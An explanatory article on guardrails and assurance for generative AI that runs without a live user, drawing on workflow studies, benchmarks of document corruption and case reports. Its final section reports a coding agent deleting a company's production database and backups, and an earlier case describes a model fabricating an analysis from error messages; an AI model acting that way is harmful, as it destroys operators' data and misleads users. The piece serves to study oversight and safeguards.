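# Guardrails and quality assurance for generative AI that runs without a live user

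## What is generative AI that runs without a live user?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to an instruction. Most people know it as a chat assistant, where a person types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Much of it now runs without a live user. Programs send the instructions and receive the results, which go into a database, an inbox or a code repository before anyone has read them. An *unattended system* is a generative AI application whose outputs or actions take effect without a user watching it produce them.

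"Unattended" means only that no one checks the model's output before it takes effect. People still design these systems, choose what goes into them and often look at the results later, as an accountant does when opening the ledger on Monday.

### Language models and tool calls

The core of most such systems is a large language model, a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in any passage. To write an answer, the software picks a token based on those estimates, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model assigns 70% to "paid" and 20% to "settled", most runs continue with the first word and some with the second, and every later token depends on that choice. Sending the same invoice twice with the same instruction can therefore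 produce different wording, and occasionally a different number. Operators can reduce this variation by turning down the randomness, but small numerical differences between computing runs can still change the pick when two tokens are almost equally likely, and a new version of the model changes the estimates themselves.

A model alone only produces text, and it acts on other systems through a *tool call*. The developer supplies a list of functions, such as looking up a customer or sending an email, and the model writes a structured request that names one of them and fills in the details. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to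 other agents. Many unattended systems are not agents in this sense, because the model only returns text and fixed code handles the other steps.

### Three kinds of unattended system

A *batch job* processes many items together, often on a schedule, with no conversation. Invoice processing is the standard example. Scans collect during the day, and at night a program sends each one to a model, asks for the vendor, amount and due date in a fixed format, and writes the answers into the accounts database. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a public template for the same task on n8n, an open-source platform where users automate work by connecting steps in a diagram. The template handles invoices as people upload them to Slack, a workplace chat service, but an overnight run would use the same steps. Character-recognition software turns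 the file into text, and a Claude model extracts the fields from that text. Ordinary code then strips stray formatting, normalises the numbers, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records before choosing the next step.

An *automatic publisher* sends generated text straight to readers. For example, a workflow might collect the previous day's customer complaints each morning, have a model summarise them and post the summary to a channel that the whole support team reads. The team usually sees the summary without the original complaints, and by the time the first reader spots a mistake, it has already gone to everyone.

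A *background agent* uses tools to carry out a multi-step task without anyone watching the steps. Given a failing software test, an agent might read the error, open and edit the relevant files, run the test again, try something else if the test still fails, and save the change to the code repository. Another might merge duplicate records in a customer database. Each step depends on the result of the last one, so nobody can list all the actions beforehand.

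Whether an AI tool is an assistant or a background agent depends on the user's behaviour as much as on the software. An assistant works as a background agent when its user types a prompt and leaves it to run unattended. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that each user prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic also used data from spring 2026 to compare how people produce blog posts and articles in its chat products and in Claude Code. The median chat conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

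| System | Who sees the output | When | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | The person who asked | As it appears | Usually nothing outside the conversation |
| Batch job | A clerk or auditor who opens some of the records, or nobody | Hours to months later | The data are in the database, and payments or reports may rest on them |
| Automatic publisher | The readers | On delivery | The message has reached the whole list |
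| Background agent | Whoever reviews the finished work or runs into its effects | After the last step | Files or records have changed, and other software may have used them |

Real systems mix these. One n8n template in the study by Tang and colleagues checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, labels new messages by category and writes draft replies. It applies the labels unattended, but a person has to send the replies. Requiring a person to approve an output or action before it takes effect is called keeping a *human in the loop*.

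### Guardrails and assurance

People discussing how to make such systems safe to leave alone often use "guardrail" and "assurance" interchangeably. A *guardrail* is a check or limit outside the model that blocks, changes or holds an output or action while the system runs. The invoice template has several, including the duplicate check and a branch that sends ambiguous invoices to a person, who can approve them as paid or unpaid or archive them. *Assurance* is the work of producing evidence that a system does its job within stated limits. For the invoice system, that could mean running it on 500 old invoices whose correct amounts the accounts department already knows and counting the errors.

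A guardrail acts on a single invoice as it is processed, while assurance supports a claim about invoices in general, and neither replaces the other. As Tang and colleagues point out, the template's checks mainly catch malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous outputs, and do not fully validate the extracted fields against the original invoice. Suppose the model returns 1,430 for an invoice that reads 1,340. The number is well formed and the vendor is real, so the output can pass every check if the database has no earlier record of that invoice. The company can learn how often this happens only by comparing outputs with known answers. However, a good score on the 500 old invoices will not stop a bad record from going through overnight.

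### How common are such systems?

No one seems to have directly counted unattended systems. Researchers have counted workflow designs, interviewed development teams and classified requests to models, but this work gives only indirect evidence of how many unattended systems there are.

The n8n study by Tang and colleagues is the largest count of designs. It covers 6,003 public templates that use a language model, excluding duplicates and templates with no working logic. The platform stores each template as a structured text file listing its steps and their connections. Starting from every model step, the researchers' program followed the connections for up to six steps and recorded whether they led to an external action, such as an email, a message or a database write, and what stood in between. If any path ran through a human approval step, the whole workflow counted as human-gated. If none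 did, but a path ran through a rule, a parser or a branch, the workflow counted as logic-gated. Workflows with only direct paths to an action went into a separate category.

A person stood between the model's output and an external action in 167 workflows, or 2.78%. The output reached an external action through a rule-based path in 41.80% of workflows and directly in 26.52%, together 68.32%. The program found no path from the model to an external action in another 22.71%, and it could not trace a model step at all in the remaining 6.20%. Even without those last two groups, human approval is rare, appearing in only about 3.9% of the 4,268 workflows where the output reaches an action.

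The result is solid evidence about how the workflows are designed. A manual check of 200 workflows found that the program had read their paths correctly. The labelling rule also leans towards finding human control, since one approval step is enough even if other paths bypass it. However, the program recognised approval only from explicit signs, such as a dedicated approval step or the phrase "wait for approval", so it may have missed less formal reviews.

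The study is much weaker as a measure of prevalence. Public templates include tutorials and demonstrations, companies keep many of their production workflows private, and a template file doesn't show whether anyone runs it or adds an approval step first. Some n8n workflows also start from a chat message, so a direct path to a messaging service can be an ordinary chatbot with a user reading the reply. A workflow can count as "logic-gated" without any check on output quality, because a branch that only sorts messages by topic qualifies. The study does establish that people who publish these designs seldom build in a human approval step.

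*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with the teams behind 20 systems in production or pilot operation in 2025. Fifteen of the 20 can run asynchronously, meaning that nobody has to wait for the answer, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five, including voice agents, need to respond in real time. A person may still read an asynchronous system's output closely. One of the 20 prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, who may well read them before they go out, and 92.5% of the deployed systems in the paper's accompanying survey serve human users rather than other software. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Most of the teams interviewed could let their systems run unwatched, but the 15 cases don't show how many do.

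Anthropic's usage data cover far more activity. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks both the chat product and the application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) classified one million API records from August 2025. It found automation in 77% and augmentation in 12%, against a nearly even split in the chat product. "Automation" covers requests in which the user hands over a whole task, whether or not they then give feedback. "Augmentation" covers learning, working on something jointly and asking for comments on one's own work.

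The 77% is not the share of API use that is unattended. It includes the feedback pattern, which involves a live person by definition, and fully delegated requests, which may come from an app whose user is waiting at the screen. Each record is also a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so it does not show who read the output or what happened next.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* for January (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that automated use still dominated API traffic in the next sample, from November 2025. Office and administrative tasks had risen by three percentage points to 13%, which the researchers took as a sign that businesses were automating routine work such as email management and document processing, the kind of work in the invoice example.

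The March edition, *Learning curves*, then reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" in a sample from 5 to 12 February, but gave no percentage in the main text (Anthropic, 2026). Some companies may have put people back into their processes, but the traffic had also changed. Claude Code had grown into a large share of the sampled API records, and it splits a coding job into many smaller calls, which the analysis labels as distinct tasks. For example, if 100 automated invoice requests are joined by 100 calls from coding sessions in which a developer and the model work together, the automated share drops from 100% to 50% although no invoice process has changed.

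It is unclear how much of the actual fall this splitting caused. Anthropic discusses the splitting in relation to a different measure, the concentration of usage among a few tasks. In the same sample, however, the shares of two kinds of automated workflow, sales outreach and the monitoring of markets and trading positions, had at least doubled in three months. The later edition, with data from spring 2026, does not settle the matter either. Its main text gives no new automation share for the API, and Anthropic had by then switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling because long agentic sessions were replacing chats. The 77% figure describes August 2025 and is therefore a poor guide to late 2026.

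A separate Anthropic analysis of 998,481 tool calls made through its API found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% figure is not directly comparable with the n8n result, because the n8n study counts designs with an approval step before the action, while Anthropic counts single actions and accepts any visible form of human involvement. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where one job can produce many file edits and so weigh heavily in the total. Claude classified the calls from the context around each one, and could not see any review a customer did afterwards. Human involvement was less common on harder work, at 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

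Even if the 73% figure is accurate, roughly a quarter of tool calls show no sign of a person. The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions excluded non-interactive use, the most clearly unattended work, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity" and has not yet measured.

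## What is lost when no user is watching?

A common argument is that unattended systems need stronger guardrails than chatbots. Chatbot users do part of the quality control, even though nobody planned it that way. An unattended system has no such user and can repeat a mistake across thousands of items before anyone looks, so something else has to do the user's work. How much work that involves depends on what chatbot users contribute and how well they do it.

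### The five jobs of a chat user

Chat users clarify their requests as they go. Someone who asks for last month's travel costs and gets a figure without rail fares can ask again. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A batch job's instructions have to settle such questions beforehand. If they don't specify which of two dates on an invoice is the due date, the model will pick one, and it may pick differently on the next invoice.

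A background agent can stop to ask a question, but if no user is there to answer, it has to wait or guess. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files travel receipts, runs into an unfamiliar cap on hotel prices and pauses to ask whether it should look up the expense policy. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

Complete written instructions can convey requirements better than conversation. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark, a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions and reveals the rest gradually. This roughly halved the strongest models' success rates on the same underlying tasks. An unattended job may therefore lose little if its written specification is complete, but when the specification is vague, the only person who could have filled the gaps is absent.

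Users also notice errors, because they often know something about the right answer. A traveller who booked a Tuesday flight will probably spot an itinerary that starts on Wednesday. In the overnight invoice job, the output goes straight to the accounts database, which accepts any number in the right format.

A wrong answer in a chat usually does no damage until the user acts on it. The user can check it elsewhere, ask a colleague or ignore it. In an unattended system, no one makes that decision before the answer is used. For example, a wrong amount goes into the ledger, and the next payment run uses it.

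A live user also limits how fast the work goes. Someone who reads every answer might get through a few dozen an hour, while an overnight job can process 50,000 invoices. Some users already give up this limit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers Anthropic's research into agent autonomy, reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of Claude Code sessions and experienced users over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't stopped watching altogether.

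Users can also tell the developer when something goes wrong, by clicking a thumbs-down button, writing to support or cancelling a subscription. For the invoice job, this feedback has to come from suppliers, and a supplier who has been overpaid has little reason to report the error.

### A simple model of harm

The part of the argument about scale fits into one line of arithmetic:

Harm = items per day × error rate × share of errors that pass the checks × days until detection × cost per error

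Suppose a company processes 50,000 invoices a night and the model gets 0.5% of them wrong. Without effective checks, 250 errors reach the accounts each night. If they come from a persistent fault, such as a date format that the model misreads, and nobody finds it for ten nights, the total is 2,500. If each error costs $20 to fix, the cost rises from $5,000 after one night to $50,000 after ten.

The company can reduce the total in several ways because the terms multiply. A check that catches 80% of the errors leaves 500 after ten nights. Finding the fault after two nights, with no check, also leaves 500, and doing both leaves 100.

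| Term | How a live user reduces it | What can reduce it without one |
|---|---|---|
| Items per day | Reads and types at human speed | A cap on items or payments per run |
| Error rate | Clarifies the request and supplies missing facts | A fuller specification, narrower inputs, testing before release |
| Share of errors that pass | Notices the mistake or decides not to act | Format checks, business rules, holding doubtful cases for a person |
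| Days until detection | Complains soon after seeing the answer | Monitoring, regular samples, comparison with bank statements |
| Cost per error | Tries the answer on something small first, or undoes the step | Spending limits, a delay before payment, a way to restore old records |

Guardrails mainly reduce three of the five terms: the number of items, the share of errors that pass and the cost of each error. A company that only adds guardrails to make up for the missing user does little about the other two, because lowering the error rate takes design and testing, and detecting errors faster takes monitoring.

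The model makes some important simplifications. It gives every error the same cost, but 250 errors that cost $20 on average could be 249 trivial ones and a single loss of nearly $5,000, in which case a payment limit would do more good than a lower error rate. It also treats cost as independent of delay. A wrong amount may enter a tax return or a report to investors after a few weeks, so late detection can make each error more expensive as well as allowing more errors to occur. Finally, detecting an error prevents later ones only if they share its cause, so it does not help if the AI makes scattered mistakes for unrelated reasons.

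### How often do users catch mistakes?

Users often push back on a model's answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled user messages in two public collections of chats, looking for those that rephrased the request, pointed out an error, asked for something missing or praised the answer. Such feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in one collection, where people mostly compare models, and in 30 of 34 in the other, which comes from a free chat service. Praise was rare, so most of the feedback expressed some dissatisfaction. The sample is small, and the rates are probably too high for chat in general, because the sample leaves out everyone who read one answer and left, and the first collection came from an earlier project that had picked out conversations with feedback in them.

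*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger sample, almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes, mostly because the developers chose not to keep the rest. An unattended agent that saves everything it writes would have kept much of that discarded code. However, the developers were early adopters, and rejected code is not always wrong, since people also change their minds about what they want.

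Users' corrections help models fix their responses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 responses that real users had criticised and had models revise them with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. A model graded the revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations. Agreement was much better in a second test with deliberately inserted errors, where the large model's rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. A second automatic pass can therefore fix many of the problems a user would have pointed out, especially with a strong model, but some problems need information that only the user has.

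Counts of corrections leave out the errors that users never noticed, so researchers have to plant errors to measure how often people miss them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Two of the three answers broke a requirement listed on the same screen. People who got their answers directly accepted 39% of the flawed ones unchanged. When the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, people accepted 52% and spent less time reading. Answering questions apparently made people feel understood and so check less, which means that clarifying a request can make users less likely to notice errors.

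Users can reject an answer without finding what is wrong with it. The participants named the planted error in only 38% of flawed answers without clarifying questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Four in five had said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. Factual errors were even harder to identify. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a statement that contradicted the linked source. If users identified the errors in 38% of 250 wrong answers, they would miss the errors in the other 155. At the pilot's rate for factual errors, they would miss about 238.

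Users don't reliably reject wrong advice or admit that they don't know, either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants used an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. They overrode its wrong advice in only 35% to 44% of cases, depending on the interface. Across all trials, they overrode correct advice about twice as many times as wrong advice. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to advice that was usually wrong almost stopped answering "I don't know" and became more confident.

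People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the chatbot 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who never saw the correct answers. Much of a chat user's usefulness as a check therefore comes from seeing results outside the chat, such as a recipe that fails or a program that crashes. An unattended system needs a similar source of correct answers, which for invoices could be the supplier's monthly statement.

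Users' complaints to the developer are also incomplete. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, along with their ratings and notes on how each had gone. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1% of the conversations had failed by the students' own account. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4 and mentioned only in the note that about 10% of the material was inaccurate. A developer who saw only the transcript and the rating would have counted that conversation as a success. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rate is weak evidence about chat in general.

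Users can expose a fault quickly even if each of them rarely reports errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 250 different people a wrong answer in one day and only one in a hundred of them reports it. The chance of at least one report is about 92%, and more will follow if the fault continues. The invoice job could make the same 250 errors without anyone seeing them. So for faults that affect many people, the loss of complaints may matter more than the loss of each user's proofreading.

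### When does unattended work need less protection?

The evidence so far weakens the argument, because live users missed many errors anyway. A user can even make the result worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 people in Britain work through written medical scenarios as if they had the symptoms. When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to a model, it identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that could use a search engine or any other method.

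In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A batch job that passes the whole document to the model avoids both kinds of loss. It still needs its own checks, because even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, only 56.3% of the time.

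Many unattended systems also handle a narrower range of inputs than a chatbot, where people can type anything. An invoice system receives invoices, so its developers can collect old examples and write rules for what a valid one looks like. This advantage is smaller for agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. They conclude that people need to supervise agents while they run, but they also describe users who tire of approval requests and agents that produce material faster than anyone can review it.

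That conclusion applies best to agents with broad permissions and open-ended tasks, and companies can limit both. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and the interviewed teams had often traded some capability for control. Better models also reduce the need for correction. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 coding tasks from real sessions, with a simulated user who stepped in when the agent went off track. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections.

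Running without a live user also allows more time for checking. A voice assistant has to answer within a second or two, so it has little time to check its answer. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer, and that 17% had no explicit time limit. An overnight job can read each invoice twice, add up the line items, compare the total with the purchase order and hold any mismatch until morning. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, and they miss them independently, only 4% get past both, or 10 of the 250. If both checks fail on the same blurred scans, the second catches almost nothing new and about 50 errors still get through.

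The harm an error does can matter more than any other factor. At the same 0.5% error rate, a job that adds search tags to 50,000 archive photos a night produces 250 wrong tags. These are easy to change and cost perhaps a few cents each, so an occasional spot check is enough. By contrast, two participants in the study by Bean and colleagues described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Both conversations had a live user, but few patients know enough to catch such a mistake, and following the advice could be fatal. The medical chatbot needs far more protection than the unattended photo job.

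### Matching safeguards to the job

A company therefore has to replace the user's five functions in proportion to the volume of work, the severity of a mistake and how hard it is to reverse. This means that unattended systems don't always need stronger guardrails.

Applying the rule can lead to different safeguards within one system. For the 50,000 routine invoices, volume is the main concern, so the company needs automatic checks on every item and a way to spot a persistent fault within a day or two. The same job might also update suppliers' bank details, perhaps three times a night. Three items add little to the volume term, but a payment to the wrong account can be large and hard to recover. Someone should confirm each of those changes with the supplier before any payment is made, even if the model has never got one wrong.

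## How do unattended systems fail, and who notices?

A *silent failure* is a wrong result that raises no error message and that other software handles as normal. For example, an overnight invoice job might read 1,340 as 1,430 and produce a table that looks fine. If the job had crashed instead, the accounts department would have found an empty table in the morning and called someone.

As with users' corrections, records of silent failures contain only those that somebody noticed. Controlled tests avoid this gap.

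### How badly do models damage documents?

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing work that people might hand over without checking the results. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each of the 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a handful of editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't need.

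Every task comes with a second instruction that undoes it. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the two versions, without having to write out a correct answer. They ran ten round trips in a row, so each document went through 20 edits.

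The researchers wrote a program for each domain that breaks a document into its parts and scores how well they match, because a character-by-character comparison would have penalised harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Shuffling the ingredient list doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g can lower it a lot.

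All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows the average scores of the three best models and the older GPT 4o, along with the share of runs in which the score fell by ten points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
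| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points on a similarity score across many documents. Most documents did not lose a steady few percent per edit, and drops of ten points or more in a single round trip account for about 80% of the total loss. Between those drops, the documents often came back almost perfect. About half of the runs with Claude 4.6 Opus had no drop that large, so its average score of 73.1% mixes documents that survived fairly well with others that lost far more.

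Checking a system only at the start can miss infrequent but severe errors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first round trip went badly wrong in only 6.5% of runs, but about a third of the remaining runs went badly wrong later.

The type of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it. Counting records before and after an edit would catch many deletions, but it would miss wrong amounts in a ledger that still had the right number of entries.

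The results varied greatly by domain. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the researchers' threshold for readiness for delegated work, in only 11 of the 52 domains. A company can't assume that a model that preserves code well will also preserve the content of an earnings statement.

### What does the 25% apply to?

The experiment most closely resembles a background agent that keeps editing the same files. An invoice job reads each document once and never rewrites it, so errors can't build up as they did here. The models also worked without the checks a company might add, such as comparing totals before and after each edit. In the harm model, DELEGATE-52 measures the error rate but not the share of errors that would get past checks.

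Some features of the design probably make the scores too high. The instructions were complete and precise, which real requests often aren't. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, and a half-finished edit is easier to undo. The documents were also short. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% with 10,000 tokens. Damage also kept accumulating in longer runs, although more slowly, and GPT 5.4 scored below 60% after 100 edits.

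The scores may also be lower than a well-built agent would get. The main test made models write out whole files, which makes accidental changes more likely in text the edit should have left alone. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run code. All four did slightly worse than without them, with GPT 5.4 dropping from 71.5% to 68.3%. However, this was a basic set-up, and the researchers don't present it as equal to the best agent software.

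The 25% figure also dates from the spring of 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, and progress on this test had been fast. OpenAI's GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Newer models probably do better, but we can't tell from the trend alone whether they still make rare, severe errors.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Benchmarks measure model errors, but a working system can also fail in its schedules, file paths, logs and alarms. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) tracks these failures in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes and news, have language models analyse them, and send the results to a person over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu, an independent researcher, owns and operates the system with help from Claude.

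Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed green. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An unusual character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
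| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Software reported an exhausted quota as "Bad Gateway", which told the owner nothing useful |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The fabricated analysis began when a malformed character in web text broke a request to a model. The server returned an error message, and a faulty logging function saved it where the next step expected research notes. A model then received error messages like this one, with an instruction to find trends across them. It wrote a confident account of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a tiny change that sent log messages to a separate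 channel.

Wu breaks almost every incident down into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. Here the malformed character was the trigger, the misdirected log was the amplifier, and the lack of an alarm was the concealer. Removing that character would have achieved little, because there will always be others like it on the web.

### Why did the tests stay green?

By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code against expected results, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system's setup with written rules. Some of them contained the same mistake they were supposed to catch. In the missing-file case, the test arranged its sample files according to the same wrong assumption as the program, so it passed even though the files on the real computer were arranged differently.

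Other checks did nothing. The checking program looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in another. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each of the 67 and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing no alarm.

Many failures also occurred where no test ran. In the 60-day case, a backup to an external disk failed because the operating system denied the backup program access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

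A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's messages as an ordinary user would and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Unit tests found almost none. Wu acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because faults that tests catch before release never become silent incidents and so aren't counted. The study therefore shows that a reader found many of the faults left after testing, but not that a reader finds more faults than 4,286 tests do.

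Wu also examined the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks at the time could have caught them. The checks would not have fully caught any of them, but might have given a partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the earlier checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system.

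A study of one system can show that these mechanisms exist and that a dashboard can stay fully green through weeks of failure, but it can't show how common they are. The system's one owner, who is unusually attentive, classified the incidents together with Claude, and nobody classified them independently. The study also omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so some failures may have stayed silent for more than 60 days.

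Two findings matter for other systems. First, 70% of the 22 failures, or roughly 15, surfaced because a person was reading the assistant's output, and a job that writes to a database has no such reader. Second, only four incidents involved fabrication, and in one of those a simple backup script produced the misleading text after the model call had failed. Most of the other incidents could have happened in any automated software, and a filter on the model's output would have missed them.

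### A classifier that saw only the first pages

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs health care and benefits for veterans. In early 2025, a presidential order gave it 30 days to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used language models to identify contracts the VA could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and its results from a source and published its findings on 6 June 2025.

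The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's value from this text, and a second pass then assessed whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could do without it. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

The system valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, for a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Counting how often each amount appeared would have exposed the error, and the correct figures were already in public databases.

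The program judged contracts even when information was missing. ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts describes one contract for which the model had marked every field "not found". The model treated it as a contract for administrative support and flagged it. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

This system was not fully unattended. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and the VA described several rounds of review by its staff. It is unclear how thorough those reviews were. Employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, in one case a few hours. ProPublica found that at least two dozen flagged contracts were cancelled, but this doesn't show that any were cancelled because the program flagged them.

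The public learned of the errors about eleven weeks after Lavingia wrote the program. He said VA staff corrected wrong values, so they had found some of the errors earlier, but the date is unknown. People had also reviewed the output during development, apparently looking for contracts the model had failed to flag. Those were the only past mistakes that the prompt's clarifications addressed.

Even the list of affected contracts was hard to establish. ProPublica later reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than appeared on the agency's own lists.

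### False news on the lock screen

Apple's notification summaries condensed several alerts from one app into a line or two on the phone's lock screen. In December 2024, the BBC reported that a summary of its alerts contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering a health insurance executive in New York, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, and in January 2025 it reported more false summaries, including a claim that the darts player Luke Littler was world champion before he had played the final.

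People read these errors immediately, unlike a wrong number in a database. But a reader who saw only the summary had no reason to doubt it, particularly as it appeared next to the BBC's logo. The BBC's editors would have spotted the mistake at once, but the phone wrote the summary after they had sent the alert, so they depended on readers to tell them.

Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in mid-January, about a month after the BBC's first complaint. The harm model counts the days until detection, which assumes that whoever detects a fault can stop it. The BBC detected this fault but could not switch the feature off.

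### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud host. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the deletion happened on 24 April 2026, during a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing.

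The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent could use a credential with very broad permissions. Stricter safeguards at any of these points could have contained the mistake.

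Crane's public account appeared the next day, so detection was fast but too late to help. Even a person watching the screen would hardly have had time to react. Only a required approval before the deletion would have given that person a chance to prevent it.

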